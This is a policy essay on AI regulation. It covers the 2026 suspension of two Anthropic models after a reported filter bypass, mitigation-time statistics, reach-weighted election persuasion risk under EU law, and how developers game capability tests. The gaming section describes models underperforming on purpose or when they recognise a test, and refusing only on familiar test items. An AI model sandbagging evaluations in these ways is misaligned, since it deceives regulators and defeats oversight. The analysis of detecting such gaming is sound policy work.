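In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, within days of their release. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives 9 June as the release date for both. They were versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5, for general use, had strong filters against hacking requests, while Mythos 5 had fewer filters and went to a small number of partners for defensive security work. A report by researchers at Amazon reached the government. They had found a way around Fable 5's filters that got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

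Anthropic received an export-control directive at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The directive barred all foreign nationals from using Fable and Mythos, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported the shutdown at 12:25 the next morning.

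On 26 June the government let a first group of users return to Mythos 5. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts that group at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him as citing an evaluation of "diversion risks", meaning the risk that a controlled product reaches people who shouldn't have it. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July, and the company said the model would return to the Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud platforms as quickly as possible.

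| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Directive arrives | Both models are off | About 7 hours at most |
| Release | Both models are off | 3 days |
| Directive arrives | Government approves partial return of Mythos 5 | 14 days |
| Directive arrives | Fable 5 returns | 19 days |
| Release | Fable 5 is publicly available with a new filter | 22 days |

The episode shows that a company can withdraw a model within hours if it controls the servers the model runs on. During the shutdown, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. The episode is weaker evidence of how long a repair takes, because the 19 days included government review and negotiation as well as engineering, and Anthropic's account doesn't give the date when the filter was ready or when Amazon made its discovery.

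Anthropic says its own teams, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch. The US government still learned of the bypass within three days of release, when far more people could attack them.

None of these dates shows how dangerous Fable 5 was. Anthropic tested older and weaker models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, and found that they could all produce the same exploit demonstration. It also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre considered both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* gives a different account, in which Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full hacking abilities.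 Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the finding, but its account is more specific, and anyone with Amazon's report could check it by testing the models Anthropic names. Anthropic says the directive gave no details of the security concern.

If Anthropic is right, the shutdown was a false positive. There was no newly dangerous capability to mitigate, so the 19 days measure only how long customers went without the model. If the administration is right, anyone who knew the workaround had up to three days to use it. Kahn also reported that some observers thought the government was punishing Anthropic for its dispute with the Pentagon, while others thought the company had invited the directive by advertising how dangerous Mythos was.

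Anthropic has since proposed a common scale for how severe a bypass is. Two of its four criteria, how much effort it takes to turn the bypass into an attack and how easily other people can obtain it, concern how much time defenders have. For the most severe cases, the company promises to begin deploying preliminary mitigations immediately "upon confirmation of severity". This confirmation is roughly equivalent to designation, so the promise doesn't limit how long the company takes to decide how severe a report is.

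### Cases that are still open

Average time to mitigation is misleading when it excludes unresolved cases. Suppose a regulator follows ten cases for 30 days. Developers fix five of them, on days 3, 5, 8, 12 and 20, and the other five are still open on day 30. The mean for the fixed cases is 9.6 days, but it leaves out the five slowest cases.

The median works better when some cases are still open. If the regulator defines it as the first day by which developers have fixed half of all the cases, it is 20 days, because they fixed the fifth of the ten cases on day 20. The regulator only needs to know that the other five have already taken longer, not when they will end. But the textbook median of ten numbers lies halfway between the fifth and the sixth, which in this example is unknown but must be more than 25 days.

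The mean over all ten cases is also unknown, but it must be at least 19.8 days, which is what it would be if developers fixed all five open cases on day 30. That is about twice the 9.6-day mean for the fixed cases alone. Publishing only the mean for fixed cases also gives developers an incentive to leave hard cases open, because fixing a sixth case on day 40 would raise the published mean from 9.6 to 14.7 days.

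Real cases start at different times, which complicates the count. Suppose two of the five open cases began only 10 days ago. The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, counts each case only for as long as someone has followed it. After day 8, 70 percent of the cases are still open. The two new cases leave the count at day 10, so five remain, and developers fix one of those on day 12 and another on day 20. The estimated share still open after day 20 is

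0.7 × 4/5 × 3/4 = 42 percent,

compared with 50 percent if the regulator wrongly treats the new cases as 30 days old. The method assumes that developers will fix new cases at the same pace as old ones. It also can't include cases that nobody has detected, so even a careful figure is likely to flatter the system.

### When the deadline is polling day

Before an election, the number of cases still unfixed on polling day matters more than the typical time to mitigation, because later fixes come too late for that election. If all ten cases began 10 days before polling day, seven would still be open when people voted, even though a reader might expect from the 9.6-day average that developers would have fixed most of them.

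A regulator should therefore report the share of cases still unresolved on election day, along with the exposure before mitigation. In this example, the three fixed cases had 3, 5 and 8 days of exposure, and the seven open cases had 10 days each. The total is 86 of a possible 100 case-days, so safeguards removed only 14 percent of the exposure. A fuller measure would also count the people exposed each day. Where people can vote early or by post, the regulator should repeat the calculation for the day voting opens.

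The legal deadlines are little help here. A developer who discovered an incident two weeks before an election could file its California report the day after the vote and still be on time. A persuasive chatbot wouldn't normally count as a critical safety incident in either state, because nobody has died or been injured. The American review window concerns hacking. The EU's Code lists the ability to manipulate or persuade as a source of risk, and democratic processes among the things at stake, but an incident that infringes fundamental-rights obligations has a 15-day reporting deadline, the longest in the Code.

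The June shutdown showed that emergency withdrawal is fast enough, but reversing a mistaken withdrawal may be too slow. If a government wrongly withdrew a popular chatbot two weeks before an election and took 19 days to restore it, voters would be without it until after the vote.

### Why released weights may never reach the fifth moment

Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 for everyone because it had kept the model's weights private. If a developer publishes the weights, it can still add a filter to its own chatbot and ask download sites to remove the files, but people who already have a copy can keep using it unchanged. A filter like Fable's is a separate program that checks requests and answers, and anyone running the model on their own computer can leave it out. Users can also train away any refusals the developer taught the model, and a corrected version helps only those who choose to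 install it.

If the invented model P had open weights, the company could still accurately report a fix in its main product on day 28, but the fifth moment would have no date. Such a case belongs in its own statistical category, because "still open" suggests that someone may yet close it. If more than half of all cases were like this, there would be no median time to full mitigation.

For open-weight models, most of the protection has to come before release. SB 53 counts making a model available for copying as deployment, so a large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments by the day it releases the weights. The law doesn't require the developer to delay the release if the assessment is worrying. A 30-day review window matters more for an open-weight model than for a hosted one, because a problem that testers find on day 31 may be permanent.

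Defenders can sometimes reduce the danger without touching the copies. The June executive order also set up a clearinghouse to find software vulnerabilities and coordinate repairs. Once water plant operators patch their control systems, the attacks that P can write stop working, whoever holds the weights. For hacking, the date of the patch may be a better end point than the date of the last filter, provided that operators install it. No comparable patch exists for a chatbot that persuades voters.

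## Risk that remains after mitigation, weighted by reach

The harm that a late or partial safeguard allows depends on how many people use the model in the meantime. Persuasion tests don't measure this, but a chatbot that is three times as persuasive as its rival will still change fewer votes if the rival has ten times as many users.

A capability threshold can widen that gap, because the stronger model crosses the threshold and gets safeguards, while the weaker one stays below it and may get none, however popular it is. Residual reach-adjusted risk measures both models on the same scale. It works well for harms that add up across many users, such as persuasion, but much less well for weapons, where one capable attacker among a few hundred users may be enough to cause serious harm.

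### Reach in the AI Act

The EU AI Act's Annex XIII lists seven criteria that the Commission must consider when it designates a model itself, and two of them concern reach. One is whether the model has a high impact on the EU's internal market because of its reach, which the Commission must presume once a provider has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. The other is the number of registered end-users, for which the annex gives no figure.

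The 10,000-user presumption is much weaker than the one at 10^25 FLOP, because reaching 10,000 business users satisfies only one criterion and the Commission still has to weigh the others. The number of business users is also a poor measure of a model's reach in elections. A party that builds a campaign chatbot counts as one business user but may reach a million people. If 10,000 companies use a model to sort invoices, that use exposes no voters to political argument.

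The Act is ambiguous about whether reach alone could bring a weaker model into the systemic-risk class. One recital treats a significant market impact due to reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities, and the annex refers to "capabilities or an impact". But Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, point out that the Act defines systemic risk as specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. They conclude that a risk counts only if it is significantly greater in those models than in others. On that reading, a political bias that old and new chatbots share equally would not qualify, even if they had 100 million users.

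Hacker and colleagues regard this restriction as a mistake in the law, since less advanced models can also do widespread harm. It also means a model can lose its systemic-risk status when better models appear, even though its users and risks have not changed. Their reading of the definition is persuasive, and a definition in an article carries more legal weight than a recital. But the annex is also binding, and its reference to "an impact" leaves the Commission some room to act on the basis of reach.

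### How to count a model's users

*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), another expert study for the Joint Research Centre, explains how a regulator could do this. It counts only people who interact with a model directly, by giving it an input and getting a response. Typing a question into a chatbot counts, but reading an AI-written article or scrolling through an AI-sorted feed does not.

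Röttger and colleagues are mainly concerned about bias. A chatbot that tended to argue against AI regulation when asked about it might sway each user only slightly, but across millions of users it could shift public opinion. This could happen without an attacker or an especially capable model. They accept that reach alone is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but think harms from reach are almost certainly happening already.

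They propose a different count for each way of getting access to a model:

| Access | Monthly count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chat interface with accounts | Registered users who send the model more than N requests | Someone has to choose N |
| Chat interface without accounts | Internet (IP) addresses that send more than N requests | One person may use several addresses |
| API | Users who make more than N requests to the model | One API user may run an app with many users of its own |

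N should be above 1 to exclude people who try a model once, but low enough to include casual users. For APIs, Röttger and colleagues prefer counting users to counting keys (the codes that give software access), because one user can create many keys and a key isn't tied to a particular model. Counting requests would be even worse, because one user can send so many.

Whoever makes the model available would have to report, even if another company developed it. Amazon, for example, would report how many people use Anthropic's Claude through its cloud service. The regulator would add up the monthly reports for each model, including open-weight models that many companies host.

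The proposal has two thresholds. Röttger and colleagues expect the reporting threshold to be in the thousands of users across all of a provider's models, which would require hundreds of providers to report. Above the second threshold, the trigger, reach would count towards a model's systemic risk. The trigger would probably be in the millions of users across all providers. Because almost no public data exist on how many people in the EU use each model, Röttger and colleagues can't be more exact, and they suggest collecting reports for several months before fixing either number.

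This makes the regulator dependent on companies' own figures, but Röttger and colleagues found the alternatives inadequate. Downloads from Hugging Face, a site that hosts open-weight models, don't show how many people use a model in a given month or how many of them live in the EU, and closed models have no downloads to count. Social media mentions and other signs of popularity are easy to inflate. The AI Act regulates specific models, but survey respondents generally know only that they used ChatGPT, not which version. Surveys would also need a large new sample nearly every month.

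The case against surveys is weaker for elections. A regulator can find out how many voters discussed the campaign with a chatbot without knowing which version they used, and one good survey shortly before the vote would be enough. Surveys could also cover voters who used a chatbot whose provider reports nothing.

### Who the count misses

Counting API users can greatly understate a model's reach. Röttger and colleagues deal with this by having the companies that run apps report their own users, but small apps would remain exempt. Suppose the reporting threshold is 5,000 users and 2,000 apps built on one model have 4,000 users each. The API provider reports 2,000 users and the apps report none, although 8 million people may be using the model.

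The total can also be too high, because someone who uses the same model through two apps is counted twice. Röttger and colleagues expect double counting to have a negligible effect but give no figures.

Counting users by IP address can overstate or understate their number. Someone who switches between home, work and a phone may count as three people, while everyone in an office that shares one address counts as one. A virtual private network (VPN) routes traffic through another server, often abroad, so a voter in Poland may appear to be in the United States. These errors may matter little for a total in the millions, but they matter more when estimating how many voters a chatbot reached in one small country.

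Röttger and colleagues also leave out people who run a model on their own computers solely for personal use, because they don't expect such users to add up to millions. They do count company systems that only employees can use. For elections, the serious omission is people who see AI-written material without using the model. If five campaign workers use a privately hosted model to write personal letters to 2 million voters, the model's reach is counted as five.

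Röttger and colleagues exclude such indirect exposure because otherwise nearly every internet user would count as reached by every major model. That is sensible for comparing models, but an election regulator should estimate the letters' effect separately, using the number of people who received one and how much reading it affected them.

### From users to changed votes

For direct conversations, an evaluator can express the risk to an election as a product of five factors:

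changed votes = voters reached × share having a relevant conversation × effect × persistence × share left unmitigated

A relevant conversation is one in which the model could influence the person's vote. The effect is the share of those people whose choice changes, and persistence is the share of those changes that last until polling day. The final factor is the share of the effect that remains despite the safeguards. All the numbers in the table are invented.

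| | Stronger model, designated | Weaker model, undesignated |
|---|---|---|
| Voters reached | 2 million | 20 million |
| Share having a relevant conversation | 5% | 5% |
| Effect | 3% | 1% |
| Persistence | 30% | 30% |
| Share left unmitigated | 20% | 100% |
| Changed votes | 180 | 3,000 |

Of the stronger model's 2 million users, 100,000 have a relevant conversation. The conversation changes the voting choice of 3,000 of them, and 900 would still hold their new choice on polling day. Safeguards prevent four-fifths of those changes, which leaves 180. The weaker model has a million relevant conversations, which change 10,000 people's choices and result in 3,000 changed votes.

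The weaker model therefore changes nearly 17 times as many votes, because it has ten times the reach and five times the unmitigated share, though only a third of the effect. If the regulator could protect only one model, it should choose the weaker one. Moving the safeguards from the stronger model to the weaker one would cut the total number of changed votes from 3,180 to 1,500.

Accurate information changes votes too, so a changed vote isn't necessarily a harm. A regulator concerned with deception or hidden sponsorship should count only the conversations that involve either, which would lower the second factor.

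### How reliable each factor is

The share of users who have a relevant conversation would be hard to estimate even with a perfect count of users. By Anthropic's figures, about 0.51 percent of Claude conversations were about elections and 0.01 percent were about voting recommendations. If every conversation carried those chances independently, someone who had 30 conversations before the vote would have a 14 percent chance of at least one about the election, but only a 0.3 percent chance of one about voting recommendations. Using 14 percent instead of 5 percent would raise the weaker model's total from 3,000 votes to about 8,400, while using 0.3 percent would lower it to about 180. The higher estimate is probably too high, because political conversations are likely to cluster among people who follow politics closely.

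The effect comes from experiments that assign people to a conversation, including many who would never have started one. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) compares people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, with people recruited through advertisements on Meta's platforms. The transcripts suggested that the Prolific recruits were more persuadable or more willing to engage. Few people who saw the Meta advertisements went on to have a conversation.

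The paper estimates that persuasion by chatbot costs $48 to $74 per vote, compared with $100 for persuasion by people. The comparison favours the chatbot because it assumes the chatbot's full experimental effect would carry over to a real campaign, but uses a conservative estimate for human persuaders. At the estimated chatbot rates, 180 votes would cost a campaign about $9,000 to $13,000, and 3,000 votes would cost $144,000 to $222,000.

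A persistence of 30 percent is close to what the experiments found a month after a single conversation. But people don't all have their conversations exactly a month before they vote. If the effect decays at a steady rate to 30 percent after 30 days, and conversations are spread evenly over those 30 days, the average persistence is

(1 − 0.3) / −ln 0.3 ≈ 58 percent.

This nearly doubles both models' totals. If most of the conversations took place in spring and the election is in autumn, persistence would be well below 30 percent.

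The product also assumes that each person has one relevant conversation. A second conversation with the same chatbot will probably add less than the first, since it repeats arguments the person has already accepted or resisted. In the hidden-persuasion experiment by Velez and colleagues, users who heard the chatbot's case more often were no more persuaded. If each conversation had half the effect of the one before, even an endless series would only double the effect of the first, so evaluators should count people rather than conversations.

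Opposing messages can also weaken the effect. Most experiments compare a persuasive conversation with none, but during a campaign the same voter hears from the other side too, and perhaps from its chatbot. Some voters persuaded by a chatbot may also have heard the same argument from a friend or a search result otherwise, and changed their vote anyway.

An average for the unmitigated share can hide the places where safeguards fail. Suppose the stronger model's 2 million users fall into two groups:

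| | Main app | Other companies' apps |
|---|---|---|
| Voters reached | 1.6 million | 0.4 million |
| Share having a relevant conversation | 2.5% | 15% |
| Share left unmitigated | 10% | 60% |
| Changed votes | 36 | 324 |

Across all 2 million users, the averages are still 5 percent and 20 percent, and the effect and persistence are unchanged. But the total is 360 changed votes instead of 180, because the safeguards are weakest where people talk about politics most. An evaluator should calculate the product separately for each app, language and region before adding the results.

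Delay also increases the share of the effect that remains after mitigation. If a filter that stops 90 percent of the effect is added 10 days into a 30-day campaign, and conversations are spread evenly over the campaign, the remaining share is (10 × 100% + 20 × 10%) / 30, or 40 percent, even though the developer could accurately describe the filter as 90 percent effective.

### Carrying the uncertainty through

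A single figure such as 180 looks far more precise than the factors behind it. Suppose an evaluator is 90 percent confident that each factor for the stronger model lies within these invented ranges:

| Factor | Best estimate | Range | Could be off by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters reached | 2 million | 1.7 to 2.4 million | 1.2 |
| Share having a relevant conversation | 5% | 1.7% to 15% | 3 |
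| Effect | 3% | 1.5% to 6% | 2 |
| Persistence | 30% | 20% to 45% | 1.5 |
| Share left unmitigated | 20% | 10% to 40% | 2 |

Multiplying all the low values gives about 8 changed votes, and multiplying all the high values gives about 3,900. That range is too wide, because five independent estimates are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction at once. Since the factors multiply, their logarithms add, and the evaluator can combine the errors as

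exp √[(ln 1.2)² + (ln 3)² + (ln 2)² + (ln 1.5)² + (ln 2)²] ≈ 4.7.

The 90 percent range for the stronger model is then 180 divided and multiplied by 4.7, or about 39 to 840 votes. This assumes that the errors are independent and that each factor is as likely to be twice the best estimate as half of it. Uncertainty about the share having a relevant conversation accounts for half of the combined variance on the logarithmic scale, so better data on what people ask chatbots would narrow the range more than another persuasion experiment would.

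The same method gives the weaker model a range of about 760 to 11,800 votes. If the share having relevant conversations and the persistence are the same for both models, the weaker model changes between 5 and 57 times as many votes as the stronger one. The two ranges overlap slightly, but under that assumption the overlap doesn't mean the stronger model could be the bigger risk, because any error in those two factors changes both totals by the same proportion.

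The expected number of changed votes is also higher than the best estimate. For the stronger model, the best estimate is 180, but the true number could be anywhere from 0 to 840. The high values pull the average up to about 280 under these assumptions. Residual reach-adjusted risk is an expected harm, so a regulator should report the 280 together with the range.

A range built by multiplying and dividing an estimate by a factor can never include zero, which is a problem for hidden persuasion in everyday use because it may have no effect. An evaluator who thinks there is an even chance of no effect should state that chance separately and halve the expected number.

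### Gross and net change

The weaker model causes 3,000 people to vote differently, but votes moved in opposite directions cancel out, and only the net change can affect who wins. If the model moves 60 percent of these votes towards one candidate and 40 percent towards the other, the first candidate gains 1,800 votes and loses 1,200, a net gain of 600.

If q is the share of changed votes that go to the favoured candidate, the net change is

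gross change × (2q − 1).

If a campaign runs the stronger model and all 180 votes it changes go to one candidate, the weaker model has a larger net effect only if more than 53 percent of the 3,000 votes it changes go in the same direction. A popular chatbot with no consistent lean could change thousands of votes without changing the result, which is why political bias matters so much in a widely used model. If two opposing campaigns each changed 180 votes with their chatbots, the net effect would also be zero.

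A net change of 600 votes can shift the margin between two candidates by 600 or by 1,200. Someone who switches from one candidate to the other moves the margin by two, while someone who would otherwise have stayed at home moves it by one. A net change of 600 could decide a close race if it all falls in one constituency, but spread evenly over 300 constituencies it is two votes in each.

A gross figure is still useful for judging how much influence one company has over voters, even if the result stays the same, so a regulator should publish both the gross and net figures.

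### The Digital Services Act and ChatGPT

The EU already has a threshold based purely on reach. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), an online platform or search engine with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU qualifies for the strictest duties. That is roughly one in ten people in the EU (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*).

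The threshold now applies to a chatbot, ChatGPT, which the European Commission designated as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, according to its *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, which include assessing and mitigating risks to electoral processes. ChatGPT was the only standalone chatbot on the Commission's list of designated services, as updated on 6 November. The law can also apply to a chatbot inside another designated service, and the Commission has been investigating Grok through the social network X since January 2026.

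| | AI Act, Annex XIII | Proposal by Röttger and colleagues | DSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the rule covers | A model | A model | A service |
| Whom it counts | Registered business users and end-users | People who use the model directly in a month | Average monthly users in the EU |
| Threshold | 10,000 business users; none for end-users | Probably millions | 45 million |
| Consequence | Presumed market impact, one of seven criteria | Reach counts towards systemic risk | Duties on election and other risks |

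The DSA doesn't require a service to be among the most advanced, so it can cover a weak but popular chatbot that the AI Act might miss. This is one reason Hacker and colleagues think the DSA identifies systemic risk better. Under a recital of the AI Act, a model built into a very large platform or search engine is presumed to meet the corresponding AI Act duties unless it poses significant systemic risks that the DSA doesn't cover. Hacker and colleagues argue that this presumption works only if companies assess the model and the service together, since a service's reach can turn a model's small errors into a problem for society.

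Designation was slow. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU* reported 41.3 million monthly users for the six months to March 2025, up from 11.2 million in the October 2024 figures. By October 2025 the number was about 120 million, and a Commission spokesperson said an assessment had begun (Euronews, 2025). Designation followed ten months later, and the duties take effect about 15 months after OpenAI published the 120 million figure, which was well over twice the threshold.

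Those numbers cover only part of ChatGPT's use. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page reports an average of 185.6 million monthly users for the six months to 30 September 2026, but that figure includes only people who used ChatGPT's search features. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the 159.1 million search users reported at designation are only part of ChatGPT's EU user base, because many conversations involve no web search.

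It is uncertain whether the duties cover those other conversations. *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) argues that the designation covers ChatGPT's information retrieval but not its chat function. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) had proposed treating ChatGPT as a hybrid of search engine and platform. The European Commission also calls it a "hybrid service", but one that qualifies as a search engine, and expects to have powers over related systems "where applicable". Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could count as a related system, but they also mention that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messaging, which points the other way. The Commission had not published the text of the decision by 6 November. A chatbot can argue for a candidate without searching the web, so a narrow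 reading would leave out much of the persuasion that the experiments measured.

How a company counts its users can decide whether a service crosses the threshold. The Commission's list gives LinkedIn 45.2 million logged-in users, barely above the threshold of 45 million, and 132.5 million visits by people who weren't logged in. The online shop Zalando has 74.5 million monthly users for its own retail business but 26.8 million for other sellers' content. Most figures come from the companies, though the Commission reserves the right to assess their methods and has made its own determination for some services. The Commission can also end a designation, as it did for the adult video site Stripchat in May 2025. The extra duties ceased four months later.

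For elections, the main weakness of the 45 million threshold is that it counts users across the whole EU, while most elections are national or local. The weaker model in the example, with 20 million users, would fall well below it. A chatbot with 5 million users, all in a country of 10 million people, would also fall below it despite reaching half the population. A regulator could apply the same one-in-ten proportion to each country's electorate. In a country with 8 million voters, a chatbot would then face election duties once it reached 800,000 of them.

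The DSA may also help fill the biggest gap in the formula. Its rules let approved researchers request a designated service's data to study systemic risks. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the research group AlgorithmWatch is already using these rules to study Google's AI-written search summaries. Once the duties apply to ChatGPT in January 2027, researchers could request data on how many of its users in a given country discuss an election in the weeks before the vote, and replace the invented 5 percent with a measured figure.

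## Gaming the test, and whether to keep the test secret

A company that reports its own user numbers or test results has some control over which side of a threshold its model lands on. Gaming means changing a model's designation without changing its risk. A developer that removes a dangerous ability from a model isn't gaming the test, since the regulator wants that result. Retesting with new tasks and better tools will usually distinguish the two. A model that has lost the ability to write attack software will fail the new tasks too, while a gamed model will do much better than its official score suggests.

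### What a developer can change

| Kind of gaming | What changes | What makes it harder |
|---|---|---|
| Underperformance | The model's answers on the test | New questions that the developer hasn't seen |
| Weak elicitation | The prompts, tools or time the model gets | An outside team running the same model |
| Tuning to a known test | The model's behaviour on familiar questions | Hidden questions, replaced regularly |
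| Splitting or relabelling | Which product counts as "the model" | Tests of the whole service, and duties that follow a model through changes of name |
| Timing | The release date | Duties that depend on whether people can use the model, not on when it came out |

A capability score can be too low because the developer trained the model to do badly or because the test didn't draw out the model's full ability (weak elicitation). Another team can get a higher score from the same model if the problem was weak elicitation, but a model trained to do badly will do badly whoever runs the test. Models can also underperform when they recognise a test, so a low score may mislead even if the developer is honest.

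Tuning a model to a known test matters most when the developer needs a good result, for example on a test of whether the model refuses dangerous requests. The model may learn to refuse the requests in the test but still comply with similar ones.

Splitting works because most rules apply to one model at a time. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, argues that the abilities that matter come increasingly from several models working together, so testing each model alone can miss them. De Mooy adds that developers can structure their training compute to stay under a threshold.

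Timing is harder to judge because every company plans around legal deadlines. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, suggests that developers consider allowing for a 30-day American government review in their release schedules. That is ordinary planning, but an election rule could create a worse incentive. If a law barred new releases in the 60 days before a vote, a developer with a nearly finished model would have a reason to release it just before the ban began, perhaps without completing its safety tests. Voters would then have the less-tested model for the whole campaign.

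In the EU, developers have an incentive to score low mainly when they contest the presumption based on training compute, because poor benchmark results help their case.

### The Joint Research Centre's countermeasures

Hobbhahn and colleagues use a formula that combines several benchmark results into one score. To stop developers from gaming it, they propose to ban training on the test questions, prescribe test procedures, rely on the damage that a low score does to a developer's reputation, and use the regulator's score if it is higher than the developer's.

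The training ban would apply whether the developer wanted to raise the score or lower it. Hobbhahn and colleagues expect statistical analysis or whistleblowers to expose violations. Whistleblowers are probably more important, because statistics can show that a result is odd but not that anyone intended it. The ban also has gaps, since copies of public questions spread across the web and can end up in training data by accident. A developer could also train on close imitations instead of the test itself.

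Prescribed procedures work well for question-and-answer tests, where the regulator can fix the prompt style and the number of runs. Hobbhahn and colleagues accept that it is easier to elicit less than a model's full ability in tests of agents, because the results depend on the agents' tools. They would require that agents have at least a command line, a way to run Python and a code editing tool. They also suggest that the regulator supply a ready-made version of this setup in Inspect, an open-source testing framework, although Inspect's basic agent lacked robust editing tools when they wrote.

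The official procedure doesn't require the best available tools, since its score is only meant for comparing models. That is reasonable for the EU's definition of high-impact capabilities, which is also a comparison. It would be a mistake in a test for dangerous abilities, because an attacker will use the best tools available. A developer could follow the procedure exactly and still record a score far below what an attacker could achieve.

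The regulator's score would take precedence if the regulator got "substantially better performance" using the methods the developer claimed to have used. This is the most effective of the four countermeasures against weak elicitation because it doesn't require proof of intent. However, the condition about methods is too narrow. If the regulator got a much higher score by using better tools, it would have learned something important about the model, but its score wouldn't take precedence.

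"Substantially" also needs a numerical definition. If a model's true score is exactly on the line, each independent test has an even chance of putting it above. A rule that always took the higher of two scores would designate that model three times out of four. The regulator could avoid this by overriding the developer only when the gap is larger than chance would normally produce, such as two standard errors.

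### When reputation fails to deter

Hobbhahn and colleagues argue that developers use these benchmarks to advertise their models, so a developer that scores low on purpose makes its product look worse. This is true only if customers see the score, care about it and notice the difference.

Buyers probably wouldn't notice if a borderline model was made to score just below the cut-off. Qwen2.5-72B was above it by a margin equal to about seven questions out of 198 on one benchmark. Getting those seven wrong would have lowered its result from 45 percent to 41, a difference few buyers would care about.

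Customers may also never see the result the regulator uses, so a developer could submit one set of results and advertise another, obtained with better prompts. A regulator can counter this with little effort by requiring developers to submit every result they publish for the same model, with the settings they used.

For tests of dangerous abilities, reputation can instead give companies a reason to want low scores. Hardly anyone chooses a chatbot for its knowledge of pathogens, and a low score on a weapons test is good publicity. The incentives are mixed for hacking, because security companies pay for models that are good at finding software flaws. If a company uses a model only internally, it has no customers to impress with a high score.

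For example, a company with a turnover of €1 billion might spend €5 million a year on the duties that follow designation. The EU's maximum fine, 3 percent of turnover, would be €30 million. If a lower score did not hurt the company's reputation enough to reduce sales, gaming would pay whenever the regulator's chance of catching it was below 5/30, or 17 percent. If the harm to its reputation cost it €1 million in sales, gaming would pay only below 4/30, or 13 percent. So even a noticeable loss of sales would do little to deter gaming unless the regulator also checked.

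A regulator could make gaming unprofitable in both cases by repeating the tests for only a random fifth of submissions, if it always recognised gaming in the ones it checked. If it recognised gaming only half the time, it would have to repeat the tests for at least a third of submissions to deter the company that loses no sales.

### Looking for scores bunched below the line

Economists can detect gaming without investigating any one company. When a rule starts at a cut-off, they look for an unusually large number of cases just below it.

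The best-known example is France, where many labour rules apply only to firms with 50 or more employees. The economists Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen studied French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found far more of them just below 50 employees than just above. Researchers measure this kind of excess by drawing a smooth curve through the number of firms at sizes well away from the cut-off, then comparing the curve with the actual number near 50. Other French research found a smaller excess in payroll records than in firms' own tax declarations, so some firms had apparently under-reported their staff instead of hiring fewer people. The difference is similar to that between testing a model badly and making it weaker.

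The French studies covered very large numbers of firms, but in the data that Hobbhahn and colleagues published, only four models besides GPT-4o, the reference model, are within two standard errors of the cut-off. If a model near the line is equally likely to fall on either side, all four would fall below it by chance one time in 16, or 6 percent of the time. Even the most suspicious pattern possible would therefore not meet the usual 5 percent standard for statistical significance. If gaming put twice as many models just below the line as just above it, a regulator would need about 60 models near the line to have a good chance of detecting it.

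Other features of AI testing weaken the method further. Weak models are more common than strong ones, so more scores should fall below a high cut-off even without gaming. The French cut-off stayed at 50 employees for decades, while Hobbhahn and colleagues want to revise theirs every six months. A firm can count its employees exactly, but a developer can't predict its model's score precisely, so gamed scores would spread over a range below the cut-off instead of piling up at it.

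A regulator can learn more by testing the same model on the public questions and an equal number of new ones, after using other models to check that the two sets are equally hard. If the developer had trained the model to fail the public questions, it should do better on the new ones. With 198 questions in each set, the gap would have to reach about 10 percentage points to exceed two standard errors. The regulator would need about 1,600 questions in each set to detect a gap as small as Qwen's 3.5-point margin. The method can therefore catch large manipulations but not the small ones that matter for borderline models.

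A gap can also have an innocent explanation. Nothing suggests that anyone deliberately caused DeepSeek-R1's unfinished answers, yet a statistical check would have flagged R1 ahead of almost every other model. The right response to such a result is to inspect the test records and rerun the test, not to impose a fine.

### The American test

Developers can't easily tune a model to a test they haven't seen, and the US government has chosen to keep its test secret. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts this secrecy with the EU's public criteria.

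White House Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for "the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models", meaning mainly hacking, and to decide how high a model must score to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking and electronic intelligence agency, designates these models after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser. The government may share its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

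Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. It lets a developer ask whether a model still in development would be covered. If it would be, the developer can offer the model for the 30-day review and help the government choose the "trusted partners" who get it next.

The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help build a biological weapon or persuade voters would fall outside the class. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order itself doesn't define a covered frontier model. It also warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks.

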